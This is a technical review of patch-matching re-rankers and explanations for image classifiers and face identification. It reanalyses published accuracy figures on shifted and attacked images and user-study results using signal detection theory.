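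The result still shows that a sensible-looking set of patches needn't be the most useful one. A background patch might help for two reasons. It may show habitat, which is real evidence because a bird on open water is unlikely to be a sparrow, so a box drawn there is surprising but correct. Or the patch may be next to the bird and help because its embedding includes part of the bird, in which case the box is in the wrong place.

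*DINO-QPM* also shows that a classifier's evidence can look more plausible without its accuracy improving. Zimmermann and colleagues define plausibility as the share of the evidence that falls within the bird's outline, widened slightly to allow for coarse patches. A standard ResNet-50 scored 60.7% on plausibility and 83.9% on accuracy. A version restricted to a few easily described features scored 82.9% on both.

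Zimmermann and colleagues also tried a classifier that used only DINOv2's summary token. They made its maps by applying the same final layers to the patch tokens, which played no direct part in the decision. These maps had the highest plausibility of all, 99.2%, but the researchers treat that score as less meaningful than the 95.0% of their main model, whose maps do feed into its label.

### Matching after the decision

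PAIR-X, which adds matches after a network has scored two animal photographs, tries to recover where the score came from in four steps:

1. It takes the embeddings of both photographs from a layer near the middle of the network, and matches two locations if each is the other's closest.
2. It applies layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the final cosine similarity and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. Adding up the neurons at a location gives that location's relevance.
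3. It multiplies the relevances of the two locations in each match and keeps the matches with the highest products, 20 of them in the published pictures.
4. It traces the strongest matches back to the pixels and gives each match its own color in both photographs.

The last step addresses the problem of receptive fields by coloring the pixels that fed into a match instead of assuming that they lie in a square. The product in the third step is less well justified, because each relevance measures how much a location contributed to the overall similarity, not how much it contributed together with its partner. A spot on one giraffe and a spot on the other could both be highly relevant because of other regions, and PAIR-X would still draw a strong line between them.

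Shrack and colleagues found the pictures from middle layers the most useful to look at, but later layers usually did better on their measurements. Later layers take in more of the surroundings, which makes the matches more accurate but their locations less precise.

Those measurements concern plausibility. For the first, a separate program works out how one photograph has to be shifted, turned and tilted to line up with the other. If H(p) is the position where that alignment puts point p of the first photograph, and p′ is the point that PAIR-X matched with p, the score is

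number of matches / Σ ‖H(p) − p′‖

so it is high when the matches land close to where they should. The second measurement is the share of all relevance that belongs to matched locations.

Shrack and colleagues calculated both for 34 collections of animal photographs and one of Oxford buildings. They then compared correct and incorrect pairs that the network had scored similarly. In the table, a positive number means the matches looked more plausible for correct pairs, and 0 means no difference.

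| Collection | Separation by alignment | Separation by matched relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Cows (Cows2021) | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Giraffes | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Zebrafish | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Oxford buildings | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Dogs (DogFaceNet) | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Lions | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The alignment figure was positive for 29 of the 35 collections, though below 0.1 for nine of those. On one collection, SMALST, it was −0.48, so the incorrect pairs looked clearly better. The matches did best on animals with dense, individual patterns, where they separate right pairs from wrong ones even when the network's score can't, which is what a person checking the pair needs. With dogs, eyes and noses match even in wrong pairs, but the measurements did reveal that several "different" dogs were copies of the same image under two labels. Large changes in pose also spoil the matches.

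Shrack and colleagues interviewed three people who identify giraffes professionally, one of whom had reviewed more than 100,000 images. All three preferred PAIR-X to Grad-CAM++, a common kind of heatmap. They disagreed about HotSpotter's displays. One, who had used HotSpotter extensively, liked it better than PAIR-X but could no longer run it on such a large database. Another thought it drew too many lines to follow. The three interviews show that specialists find the pictures helpful, but not whether the pictures help them make fewer mistakes.

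EMD-Corr's matches determine the ranking, but its boxes are only a rough guide to the pixels behind them. PAIR-X makes a serious attempt to find those pixels, but its matches have no effect on the result. A re-ranker could combine the two approaches by keeping its five pairs and tracing each similarity back to the pixels instead of drawing a square. The figures from Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that this would help, though not completely: on ProtoTree's birds, 65% of the similarity was still left on average as they removed the pixels that PRP ranked as most important.

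### A masking test for re-rankers

The experiments on learned parts suggest a direct test of EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, which is to check whether hiding the displayed patches changes the label more often than hiding other patches does.

The details matter, because five neighbors with five pairs each can mark up to 25 of the query's 49 patches. Hiding all of them would ruin most pictures. A better choice is the five query patches that appear in the most displayed pairs, about 10% of the image. The comparison set should consist of five other patches, drawn at random many times, with the same number on the animal as in the displayed set. Otherwise the test would only show that animals matter more than sky. CUB-200 comes with outlines of the birds, which makes this possible. The result is then

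effect = share of labels changed by hiding displayed patches − share changed by hiding random patches

If hiding the displayed patches changed 30% of the labels and hiding random ones changed 12%, for example, the effect would be 18 points.

The experimenter should hide the patches in two ways, keeping the shortlist fixed both times: by deleting their embeddings from the second stage without changing the picture, and by covering the patches in the picture and recomputing all the embeddings. Comparing the results would show where a failure occurs.

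| Deleting the embeddings | Covering the pixels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear effect | Clear effect | The boxes mark what the ranking depends on |
| Clear effect | No effect | The ranking depends on these embeddings, but their information comes from outside the boxes |
| No effect | Clear effect | The pixels in the boxes also feed the embeddings of other patches |
| No effect | No effect | Other patches can do the same job, or the shortlist had settled the vote |

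The last row needs a further test, because a classifier may recognize a goat just as well by its legs when its horns are hidden. The horns would then be replaceable rather than irrelevant. The experimenter can check by hiding everything except the displayed patches. If the label stays the same, those patches were sufficient for it.

Gray squares could themselves disrupt the network's output, so the test should use several fillings, such as blur, noise and a plausible continuation of the background. It should also leave out the queries that no reordering could affect, those with m − 30 > r, because they would dilute any effect. The most informative queries are those on which kNN and the re-ranker disagree, because patch matching certainly changed their labels. If hiding the displayed patches doesn't change those labels back more often than hiding random patches does, the display doesn't show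 why they changed.

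## Accuracy on shifted, occluded and attacked images

Patch matching could make a classifier more accurate even if the displayed boxes misrepresent what the network compared. Nguyen and colleagues report that both of their re-rankers beat an ordinary ResNet-50 on four collections of shifted images, by 1.27 to 4.82 points. But the re-rankers differ from ResNet-50 in two ways. They replace its final layer with a vote among training images, and they reorder the candidates by their patches before the vote. The plain kNN classifier makes only the first change, so its accuracy separates the two effects:

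gain over ResNet-50 = (kNN − ResNet-50) + (re-ranker − kNN)

### Voting and re-ranking in the 2022 results

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 | kNN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 36.17 | 36.18 | 37.75 | 37.62 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.09 | 24.72 | 25.36 | 25.61 |
| DAmageNet | 5.93 | 7.59 | 8.16 | 8.10 |
| Adversarial Patch | 55.04 | 59.30 | 59.43 | 59.86 |
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.77 | 74.93 | 74.40 |
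| ImageNet-ReaL | 83.04 | 82.05 | 82.32 | 81.97 |

Subtracting the columns gives the split:

| Change in points | From voting | From EMD-Corr's re-ranking | From CHM-Corr's re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | +0.01 | +1.57 | +1.44 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +0.63 | +0.64 | +0.89 |
| DAmageNet | +1.66 | +0.57 | +0.51 |
| Adversarial Patch | +4.26 | +0.13 | +0.56 |
| ImageNet | −1.36 | +0.16 | −0.37 |
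| ImageNet-ReaL | −0.99 | +0.27 | −0.08 |

The largest gain, on Adversarial Patch, comes mostly from voting rather than patch matching. Voting accounts for 97% of EMD-Corr's advantage over ResNet-50 on that dataset and 88% of CHM-Corr's. It accounts for about three quarters of the advantage on DAmageNet and about half on ImageNet-Sketch. Re-ranking accounts for nearly all of the advantage only on ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks and cartoons.

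The drop in accuracy from clean to attacked photographs leads to the same conclusion. The printed pattern lowered accuracy by 21.09 points for ResNet-50, 15.47 for kNN, 15.50 for EMD-Corr and 14.54 for CHM-Corr. EMD-Corr lost about as much as kNN, which does no matching, so its correction of the hen mislabeled "toaster" is not typical of its results on these pictures.

Voting probably resists the pattern because, to fool kNN, the attacker has to make the whole embedding point the same way as the embeddings of real toaster photographs. That is harder to do with a small sticker than fooling ResNet-50's final layer, where the attacker only has to push the pooled embedding in the one direction that raises the "toaster" score.

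On ordinary photographs, accuracy falls mainly because of voting, which loses 1.36 points on ImageNet. EMD-Corr's re-ranking recovers 0.16 points, while CHM-Corr's loses another 0.37.

The classifiers are still unreliable on shifted images. The best one mislabels about 62% of ImageNet-R, 74% of the sketches and 92% of DAmageNet.

### Unfamiliar birds

EMD-Corr's largest gain was on CUB-200, where its accuracy with ImageNet embeddings was 60.29%, compared with 54.72% for kNN. With iNaturalist embeddings, it was slightly less accurate than kNN.

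The test and training photographs of birds come from the same collection, so they are not shifted in the usual sense. The network's embeddings differ in how well they represent birds. Nguyen and colleagues see a trend across all these results, with patch comparison helping on unfamiliar images and making little difference on familiar ones. EMD-Corr fits this trend, but CHM-Corr does not, since it scored a point below kNN with the same ImageNet embeddings. Patch matching may be able to help more on unfamiliar images, but the benefit still depends on which patches the program compares.

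### The smaller tests and their sampling error

Re-ranking is slow, so the same researchers used only 5,000 images in each of some tests. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and surroundings. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other damage to the validation photographs, and the tests used the mildest level.

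| Accuracy on 5,000 images (%) | ResNet-50 | kNN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 36.54 | 34.80 | 36.56 | 35.60 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 59.56 | 59.62 | 59.70 | 59.62 |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian blur | 66.12 | 65.68 | 65.68 | 65.68 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.68 | 34.60 | 35.66 | 36.18 |

To judge such differences, suppose that on n test images one classifier alone is right b times and the other alone is right c times. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is roughly

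√(b + c) / n

If two classifiers disagree in this way on 10% of 5,000 images, the standard error is 0.45 points, so differences below about 0.9 points could easily be chance. With 50,000 images and the same rate of disagreement, the limit is about 0.3 points.

The paper does not give b and c, but the totals allow some conclusions. On ObjectNet, EMD-Corr got 88 more photographs right than kNN. That difference would be statistically significant unless the two disagreed on more than 2,000 of the 5,000 photographs, which is unlikely because both vote from the same shortlist. CHM-Corr's lead of 40 photographs is less certain. On ImageNet-C, re-ranking changed the number of correct answers by at most four. On ImageNet-A, the classifiers got 16, 25 and 23 photographs right, too few to rank them with confidence.

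The ObjectNet results also weaken the claim that these classifiers beat ResNet-50 on shifted data in general. Voting scored 1.74 points below ResNet-50 there, and EMD-Corr's re-ranking only made up that loss, classifying one more photograph correctly than ResNet-50.

On Adversarial Patch, one of the larger tests, EMD-Corr beats kNN by 0.13 points, or 65 photographs. That gain could be due to chance if the two classifiers disagree on more than about 2% of the set. The other re-ranking gains on the four shifted collections are too large to be due to chance.

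### What the attacks aimed at

Nguyen and colleagues made the Adversarial Patch images themselves. Their program placed a round pattern over 5% of each picture and adjusted it up to 500 times to make ResNet-50 label the picture "toaster" with at least 90% confidence. The attack was fairly weak, as ResNet-50 still labeled 55% of the pictures correctly. The program did not use the output of the vote or the patch scores. DAmageNet dates from 2020, two years before the re-rankers existed, so its images cannot have been designed to fool them either.

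The 2022 results therefore measure resistance to attacks that carry over from other classifiers. An attacker who knew about the re-ranker could design stronger ones. Because the Sinkhorn steps are differentiable, a program could calculate which pixel changes would most improve the match with toaster photographs. An attack on the first stage could also push every image of the right category off the shortlist, and patch matching could not bring them back. The 2022 paper reports neither kind of attack.

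### DeepFace-EMD

The biggest reported gains on shifted data come from faces. DeepFace-EMD, the 2021 system by Phan and Nguyen, identifies the person in a query photograph by searching a gallery of known faces:

1. A face network turns each photograph into a single list of 512 numbers, and the program retrieves the 100 gallery faces nearest to the query.
2. The program takes patch embeddings from the network's last convolutional layers. The grid is 8 by 8 for the network ArcFace, 6 by 7 for CosFace and 3 by 3 for FaceNet.
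3. It computes the Earth Mover's Distance over all pairs of patches, using average-pooling correlation as the default weighting.
4. It ranks the 100 faces by 0.7 times the patch distance plus 0.3 times the whole-face distance, and outputs the name attached to the top one.

All three networks are pretrained, and the method needs no further training. The answer comes from one image rather than a vote among 20, so a small change in the ranking can change the result.

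The main measure, precision at 1, is the share of queries whose top-ranked face belongs to the right person. With ArcFace on ordinary LFW photographs, re-ranking raised it only from 98.48% to 98.60%. There was little to gain, because even a perfect reordering of the 100 candidates would have reached 99.88%. Phan and Nguyen then cropped each query to a random 70% of the picture and enlarged the crop to the original size. Precision with whole-face comparison fell to 87.35%, and re-ranking raised it to 96.16%, or 96.26% with uniform patch weights. A perfect reordering would have reached 98.71%, so re-ranking achieved more than three quarters of the possible gain.

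Phan and Nguyen made the queries for the cropped test by cropping copies of all 13,233 gallery photographs, and they left the originals in the gallery. The test is therefore easier than it sounds, because much of it consists of matching a cropped photograph to its original.

The tests with drawn-on masks and sunglasses seem to share this feature, since their queries are altered versions of photographs in the gallery. R-precision, a second measure, helps to show how much this matters. If the gallery holds R photographs of a person, R-precision is the share of the top R results that show that person, so finding one copy is not enough for a high score. The table gives both measures for ArcFace. CALFW and AgeDB contain faces photographed at different ages, CFP includes faces in profile, TALFW contains faces altered to fool recognition systems, and MLFW is a separate set of masked faces.

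| Queries | Precision at 1, whole face (%) | Precision at 1, re-ranked (%) | R-precision, whole face (%) | R-precision, re-ranked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALFW, masks | 96.81 | 99.92 | 53.13 | 57.27 |
| CALFW, sunglasses | 51.11 | 54.95 | 29.38 | 30.66 |
| CALFW, cropped | 79.13 | 92.57 | 43.46 | 47.17 |
| AgeDB, masks | 96.15 | 99.84 | 39.22 | 39.22 |
| AgeDB, sunglasses | 84.64 | 87.06 | 51.16 | 50.40 |
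| AgeDB, cropped | 79.92 | 92.92 | 32.66 | 32.93 |
| CFP, profiles | 84.84 | 85.56 | 71.09 | 71.60 |
| TALFW, attacked | 93.49 | 96.64 | 81.04 | 82.72 |
| MLFW, masks | 39.79 | 48.23 | 35.10 | 41.43 |

AgeDB has about 29 photographs per person. On its cropped queries, re-ranking raised precision at 1 by 13 points and R-precision by only 0.27, so it put a correct photograph first much more often but hardly helped find the person's other photographs. In the profile test, the gallery cannot contain copies of the queries, because the queries are side views and the gallery is all frontal. Re-ranking gained less than one point there with every network.

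The MLFW results are the best evidence that DeepFace-EMD does more than find copies. Whole-face comparison identified only 39.79% of those queries, which suggests that the gallery didn't hold the same photographs. Re-ranking improved both measures by more than six points. Phan and Nguyen also trained ArcFace further on about 415,000 faces with masks added, but this raised whole-face precision only to 41.64%, well below the 48.23% from re-ranking with the original network. Re-ranking with the further-trained network reached 46.21%.

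The paper says that re-ranking improved accuracy on all the shifted queries, but in its supplement, precision at 1 fell from 88.72% to 82.22% with CosFace on CFP faces wearing sunglasses. It also fell with the two other weightings tried. TALFW, like DAmageNet, is older than the re-ranker it was used to test, so its result also concerns attacks that carried over from other systems.

### How much weight to give the patches

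The patch distance has a weight of α = 0.7, and the whole-face distance has the remaining 1 − α. Phan and Nguyen tried α at 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. On cropped faces, precision kept increasing with α. On ordinary faces, it hardly changed until α reached 1, where the score uses patches alone and precision fell to about 95%. They chose 0.7 as a compromise, because the best balance depends on how damaged the query is, which is usually unknown in advance. EMD-Corr in effect sets α to 1, so it has no whole-image distance to protect its accuracy on undamaged queries.

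The paper also says that ranking the entire gallery by patches, with no first stage, was consistently less accurate. The figures in its supplement are more mixed:

| Precision at 1 (%) | Patches over whole gallery | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faces, average-pooling correlation | 83.35 | 98.60 |
| Ordinary faces, uniform weights | 97.85 | 98.66 |
| Cropped faces, average-pooling correlation | 55.53 | 96.10 |
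| Cropped faces, uniform weights | 98.62 | 96.26 |

The drop to 55.53% occurred only with average-pooling correlation, which recalculates the patch weights for every gallery face. Among 13,233 faces, some wrong person's weights will probably concentrate on a few patches that happen to match the query well, and the shortlist removes most such faces before re-ranking. With uniform weights, searching the whole gallery found the right person for more of the cropped queries than the two-stage method did, but its R-precision was lower (76.19% against 78.08%) and it took about four times as long.

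The shortlist therefore guards against bad patch matches, and it helps on ordinary faces with every weighting. It can hurt on cropped faces, because whole-face comparison handles cropping badly but still determines the shortlist and 30% of the final score.

### A faster successor

The transport step is slow, and its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of patches. *Fast and Interpretable Face Identification for Out-Of-Distribution Data Using Vision Transformers* (2023), a follow-up to DeepFace-EMD, replaces it with a small transformer. The transformer reads the patch embeddings of both faces together, so each patch can draw on every patch in the other face. It then produces one embedding per face, and the two are compared by cosine similarity. It was trained on two million pairs of faces, and in half of the pairs both faces belonged to the same person.

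| Precision at 1 (%) | DeepFace-EMD | Transformer re-ranker |
|---|---|---|
| CALFW, masks | 99.79 | 99.29 |
| CALFW, sunglasses | 54.95 | 54.00 |
| AgeDB, masks | 99.84 | 99.28 |
| AgeDB, sunglasses | 87.06 | 86.75 |
| TALFW, attacked | 96.64 | 94.03 |

The transformer re-ranked more than twice as fast as DeepFace-EMD (24 seconds against 53 in one test) and scored less than a point lower on covered faces. The gap was much larger on the attacked faces in TALFW, where the transformer improved on whole-face comparison's 93.49% by only about a sixth as much as DeepFace-EMD did.

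Another test in the follow-up, which involved deciding whether two MLFW photographs showed the same person, supports comparing the two faces jointly. The transformer that processed both faces together was right on 73.00% of pairs, while a similar one that processed each face separately was right on at most 57.92%. The original ArcFace network, without a transformer, reached 70.75%, which is 2.25 points below the joint version.

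### When comparing patches should help

If a mask occludes the query face and nobody in the gallery wears one, the masked patches match every candidate about equally badly. They add a similar amount to each score, so the ranking depends mainly on the visible patches. The weighting can help by reducing the mask's influence. Average-pooling correlation often does this, and it also gives less weight to the mouth of the unmasked gallery face.

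The results suggest that patch weighting matters mainly for coarse grids. With ArcFace's 64 patches, three weightings all scored 99.92% on masked CALFW faces, even though one of them often gives the mask extra weight. With FaceNet's nine patches, the same three scored between 90.80% and 96.67%.

Matching can't restore information that an occlusion hides. Sunglasses cover less of the face than a mask, but ArcFace scored 51.11% on CALFW images with sunglasses, and re-ranking added fewer than four points. The eyes are apparently so important for telling people apart that the remaining patches can't replace them.

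Comparing patches should also help when images are misaligned, which may explain why accuracy rose so much more on cropped faces than in any of the ImageNet tests. ArcFace's final layer has separate weights for each position in the grid, so an eye that shifts to another cell can be multiplied by weights learned for a forehead. Transport ignores position and can match the eye in any cell. ResNet-50 instead averages its patches, so the whole-image stage of EMD-Corr already tolerates some movement and leaves fewer errors for re-ranking to correct.

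Newer networks remain sensitive to small shifts. *Lost in Translation* (2024) looked up DINOv2's nearest neighbor for each of the 1,024 possible crops of 224 by 224 pixels from an image 256 pixels wide. As the crop moved smoothly across the image, the nearest neighbor switched back and forth among several images, sometimes after a shift of one pixel. The neighbors were still sensible, such as birds similar to the redshank in the query. A vote among 20 neighbors would remove much of the instability that comes from using only the top image.

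Re-ranking should also help with small objects, such as the ibex against the sky, although the 2022 paper didn't test whether gains were larger for them in general.

Re-ranking helps little or not at all when every patch is damaged. Blur leaves no clean region to match, and kNN, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr all scored 65.68% on the blurred photographs. DAmageNet's changes also cover the whole image, which probably explains why re-ranking adds only about half a percentage point there.

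The other condition is a shortlist that doesn't include the right category. Lengthening the shortlist doesn't easily fix this, because it also lets in more wrong candidates with a few patches that match well. Nguyen and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 200 candidates, and 50 worked best.

### Newer image networks

ResNet-50 was already old in 2022, and far stronger networks have since appeared. Researchers often test these networks by keeping their features fixed and training a single layer on ImageNet labels. This linear classifier is the counterpart of ResNet-50's final layer. *DINOv3* (2025) reports such tests for DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) ran kNN on a smaller DINOv2 and compared it with published results for a linear classifier. In the two ResNet-50 rows below, the ImageNet-A and ObjectNet figures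 come from the 5,000-image tests.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, final layer | 36.2 | 24.1 | 0.0 | 36.5 |
| ResNet-50, EMD-Corr | 37.8 | 25.4 | 0.5 | 36.6 |
| DINOv2 large, kNN | 62.8 | 61.5 | 58.8 | not reported |
| DINOv2 large, linear classifier | 74.4 | 59.3 | 71.3 | not reported |
| DINOv2 giant, linear classifier | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 |
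| DINOv3 (7 billion parameters), linear classifier | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 |

Changing the network has improved accuracy far more than re-ranking did. DINOv3 is 55 points ahead of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, where re-ranking with EMD-Corr added 1.6. The comparison slightly favors the newer networks, because their huge training sets very likely include drawings and cartoons. Such images differ from the labeled photographs, but probably not from everything the network saw in training.

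The benefit of voting has not carried over reliably from ResNet-50 to DINOv2. With ResNet-50, kNN at least matched the final layer on all four large shifted datasets. With DINOv2, it was 2.2 points better than the linear classifier on sketches but 11.6 points worse on ImageNet-R and 12.5 points worse on ImageNet-A. The linear results come from a separate evaluation, so different procedures may explain some of the gap. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same kNN scored about 83.5% and the linear classifier scored 86.3%.

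Geirhos and colleagues improved the kNN results in two ways that don't involve patches. First, they added a very large collection of automatically labeled images to the ones kNN searches, which raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 62.8% to 73.7%. Second, they gave the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash the query and its 50 nearest neighbors with their labels, and asked it to name the category. This raised accuracy to 72.3% on ImageNet-R and from 61.5% to 72.5% on ImageNet-Sketch. Gemini can also recognize a lot in images without any neighbors, so the improvement doesn't measure how much reordering the shortlist alone could help.

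They also noticed that equal votes become less accurate as the number of neighbors grows, because distant neighbors count too much. Their alternative gives the neighbor at each rank a weight of

1 / (2 + rank)

With DINOv2 on ImageNet, this improved accuracy from 83.2% to 83.6%. It could help a re-ranker more, because an equal vote among 20 images discards most of the ranking from the patch comparison.

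The closest recent test of re-ranking itself concerns bronze dwarfs. Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, collected 1,691 photographs of 306 small statues in Wrocław, many of them near-identical, and used DINOv2 and DINOv3 to find the statue in a query. To imitate a visitor with a new camera and viewpoint, the program ignored all gallery photographs by the person who took the query. It then matched local details between the query and each of the ten best candidates, counted the matches n that fit a single change of viewpoint, and ranked the candidates by

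s + w × min(n, 30) / 30

where s is the whole-image similarity and w is a weight chosen on other statues.

Comparing whole images with DINOv2 identified the right statue for 81.8% of 1,157 queries. Re-ranking with trained matchers raised this to 85.5% for LoFTR and 84.4% for DISK with LightGlue. On DINOv3's shortlists, DISK with LightGlue added 2.0 points and reached 87.2%. SIFT, an older, hand-designed method, did not measurably improve the results of either DINO model. DINOv2's top ten lacked the right statue for 107 queries, so reordering them could not have raised accuracy above 90.8%.

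These results show that a detailed second comparison can still improve on a strong network, but the tests differ from those of 2022. The program was looking for the same physical object, whose details stay in the same arrangement, whereas two ibexes can stand in different poses. The shift was also mild. Withholding the photographer lowered DINOv2's accuracy by 12.4 points, but most of that came from having fewer reference photographs, and Kargın attributes only 2.6 points to the change of photographer. The matchers that improved accuracy were separate networks trained for matching. Comparing DINOv2 or DINOv3 features over a grid of regions, a simpler method closer to EMD-Corr, brought no improvement.

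Nobody appears to have tested whether the 2022 re-ranking gains hold with DINOv2 or DINOv3 features on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, DAmageNet or Adversarial Patch. Wickstrøm and colleagues matched parts using DINOv2, but tested their classifier only on ordinary photographs of birds, cars and pets.

Anyone who runs that test will have to deal with a side effect of the newer features. *DINO-KNN* (2026), which labels image regions by their nearest neighbors, notes that two DINOv3 patches can match because they occupy similar positions, even when they show different things. A patch of sky in the upper left of the query could match a goat's horn in the upper left of a training image. The paper's remedy is to run an image of pure noise through the network. Any pattern in the resulting features has to come from position, since the image has no content. If the columns of B are the main directions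 of that pattern, the program replaces each patch embedding z, written as a row, with

z (I − B Bᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, and rescales the result to length 1. This removes the part of the embedding that lies along those directions, so that matches depend more on what the patches show.

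## Whether matched patches help people judge a prediction

Re-ranking adds less than two points of accuracy on ImageNet and its shifted versions, leaving many predictions wrong. The boxes marking matched patches could still be useful if they helped people notice those mistakes.

Earlier experiments gave some reason to doubt that matched patches help. *HIVE* (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation, including those of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations increased people's trust even when the prediction was wrong, and did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen gave 320 laypeople a picture, a label and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted category. These neighbors raised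 people's accuracy on ImageNet from 72.44% to 76.08%, but lowered it on dog breeds from 61.71% to 57.20%. When the network predicted the wrong breed, the neighbors from that breed often looked nearly identical to the dog in the picture, which led people to accept the wrong label, an error called over-reliance.

### The 2022 experiment

Nguyen and colleagues used the same yes-or-no task to test matched patches. They recruited native English speakers online, gave them five practice examples, and kept only those who then answered every screening question correctly. That left 354 people for ImageNet and 355 for birds, or about 60 for each type of explanation. Each person judged 30 predictions, about half of them wrong.

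All participants saw the label and a confidence score. The ResNet-50 group saw no explanation. The kNN group saw up to five neighbors from the predicted category, and the EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr groups saw up to five re-ranked neighbors with the matched patches marked. Two more groups saw the re-ranked neighbors without the patches marked.

| Accuracy of users (%) | Birds (CUB-200) | ImageNet-ReaL |
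|---|---|---|
| CHM-Corr, with boxes | 69.72 | 77.23 |
| CHM-Corr's neighbors, no boxes | 65.72 | 77.56 |
| EMD-Corr, with boxes | 67.64 | 78.87 |
| EMD-Corr's neighbors, no boxes | 64.12 | 77.72 |
| kNN neighbors | 64.75 | 75.76 |
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 65.50 | 81.56 |

On birds, both groups with boxes did significantly better than all four groups without them. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and people with no explanation did best. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that explanations hinder people who already know the categories.

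However, the groups judged different classifiers, each with its own sample of pictures and its own mistakes. ResNet-50's mistakes may simply have been easier to spot. Comparing the same classifier with and without boxes avoids most of this problem. Even the "no explanation" group had some help, because all participants saw examples of the predicted category before every question: six photographs for a bird species, or three photographs and a one-sentence definition for an ImageNet category.

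### Better judgment or more rejections

When half the predictions are wrong, people who accept too readily can improve their score just by rejecting more. In the bird groups, CHM-Corr users rejected 33.73% of all predictions, while kNN users rejected 18.47%.

To separate judgment from caution, let H be the share of correct predictions that people accept and F the share of wrong predictions that they accept. With equal numbers of each,

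accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2 and acceptance rate = (H + F) / 2

Users' accuracy and acceptance rate add up to H + ½, where H is the share of correct predictions they accepted. For kNN users, H is 0.6475 + 0.8153 − 0.5 = 0.9628, so they accepted about 96.3% of the correct predictions. By the same arithmetic, they accepted about 66.8% of the wrong ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for yes-or-no judgments, assumes that each prediction gives the viewer an impression of how well the label fits. The viewer accepts the label if the impression is stronger than some cut-off. Correct labels give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups of impressions overlap. The sensitivity index d′ (d-prime) is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations:

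d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A cautious viewer has a higher cut-off, which lowers both H and F but leaves d′ unchanged. People who can't tell right labels from wrong ones have a d′ of 0, however often they accept a label.

For CHM-Corr, H is 0.860 and F is 0.466, so d′ = 1.08 − (−0.09) = 1.17. For kNN, d′ is 1.78 − 0.43 = 1.35.

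| Birds | Correct predictions accepted (%) | Wrong predictions rejected (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHM-Corr, with boxes | 86.0 | 53.5 | 1.17 |
| CHM-Corr's neighbors, no boxes | 92.7 | 38.8 | 1.17 |
| EMD-Corr, with boxes | 84.9 | 50.3 | 1.04 |
| EMD-Corr's neighbors, no boxes | 92.9 | 35.4 | 1.09 |
| kNN neighbors | 96.3 | 33.2 | 1.35 |
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 89.8 | 41.2 | 1.05 |

The boxes did not increase d′ for either classifier. CHM-Corr users with boxes caught 15 more wrong predictions in every hundred than users who saw the same neighbors without boxes, but they also rejected about seven more correct ones. A stricter cut-off for accepting predictions would produce the same trade-off. On ImageNet, d′ was between about 1.8 and 2.0 in all six groups.

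These figures don't prove that kNN users had the best judgment, because the difference of 0.18 between kNN and CHM-Corr could be chance. Its standard error would be about 0.11 even if all the answers were independent. A real but small benefit from the boxes could also have gone undetected.

The calculation pools everyone in a group, which tends to lower d′ when members differ in how readily they accept predictions. It also assumes that people's impressions vary equally for correct and wrong predictions. If they varied about a quarter less for correct ones, the results would be consistent with the kNN and CHM-Corr groups judging equally well but using different cut-offs for acceptance.

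*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) similarly argues that experiments that measure the accuracy of people working with a model can't show whether an explanation improved their understanding or only changed how much they relied on the model. It adds that pictures are poor test material because people's visual intuition can make up for a bad explanation.

### When most predictions are right

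Greater caution is useful only if the model is wrong often enough. If it is right with probability p, users' accuracy is

p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

The bird classifiers were right about 85% of the time. At that rate, CHM-Corr users would score 0.85 × 86.0 + 0.15 × 53.5 = 81.1%, kNN users would score 86.8%, and people who saw CHM-Corr's neighbors without boxes would score 84.6%. Someone who accepted every prediction would score 85%, and of the six groups only kNN users would do better.

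The boxed display helps people judge predictions better than kNN does only when the model is right less than about 66% of the time, and better than the same neighbors without boxes only when it is right less than about 69% of the time. Accuracy could be that low on shifted data, since the re-rankers label at most 38% of ImageNet-R correctly, but the 2022 experiment used only ordinary photographs.

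Whether the matched patches help also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Per hundred predictions at 85% accuracy, CHM-Corr users would reject almost nine more correct labels than kNN users and accept three fewer wrong ones. Showing the patches would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong label did at least about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, as it might when someone is deciding which mushrooms are safe to eat.

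These projections assume that people would accept and reject predictions at the same rates whatever the model's accuracy. They would probably accept more once they noticed that the model was usually right. The screening questions may have led participants to expect frequent mistakes, since the model was wrong in half of the ImageNet examples and two of the five bird examples.

On ImageNet, the same reweighting removes the advantage of users who saw no explanation. At each classifier's actual accuracy on these pictures, which is between 82% and 83%, users of all four classifiers would score between 88.4% and 88.5%.

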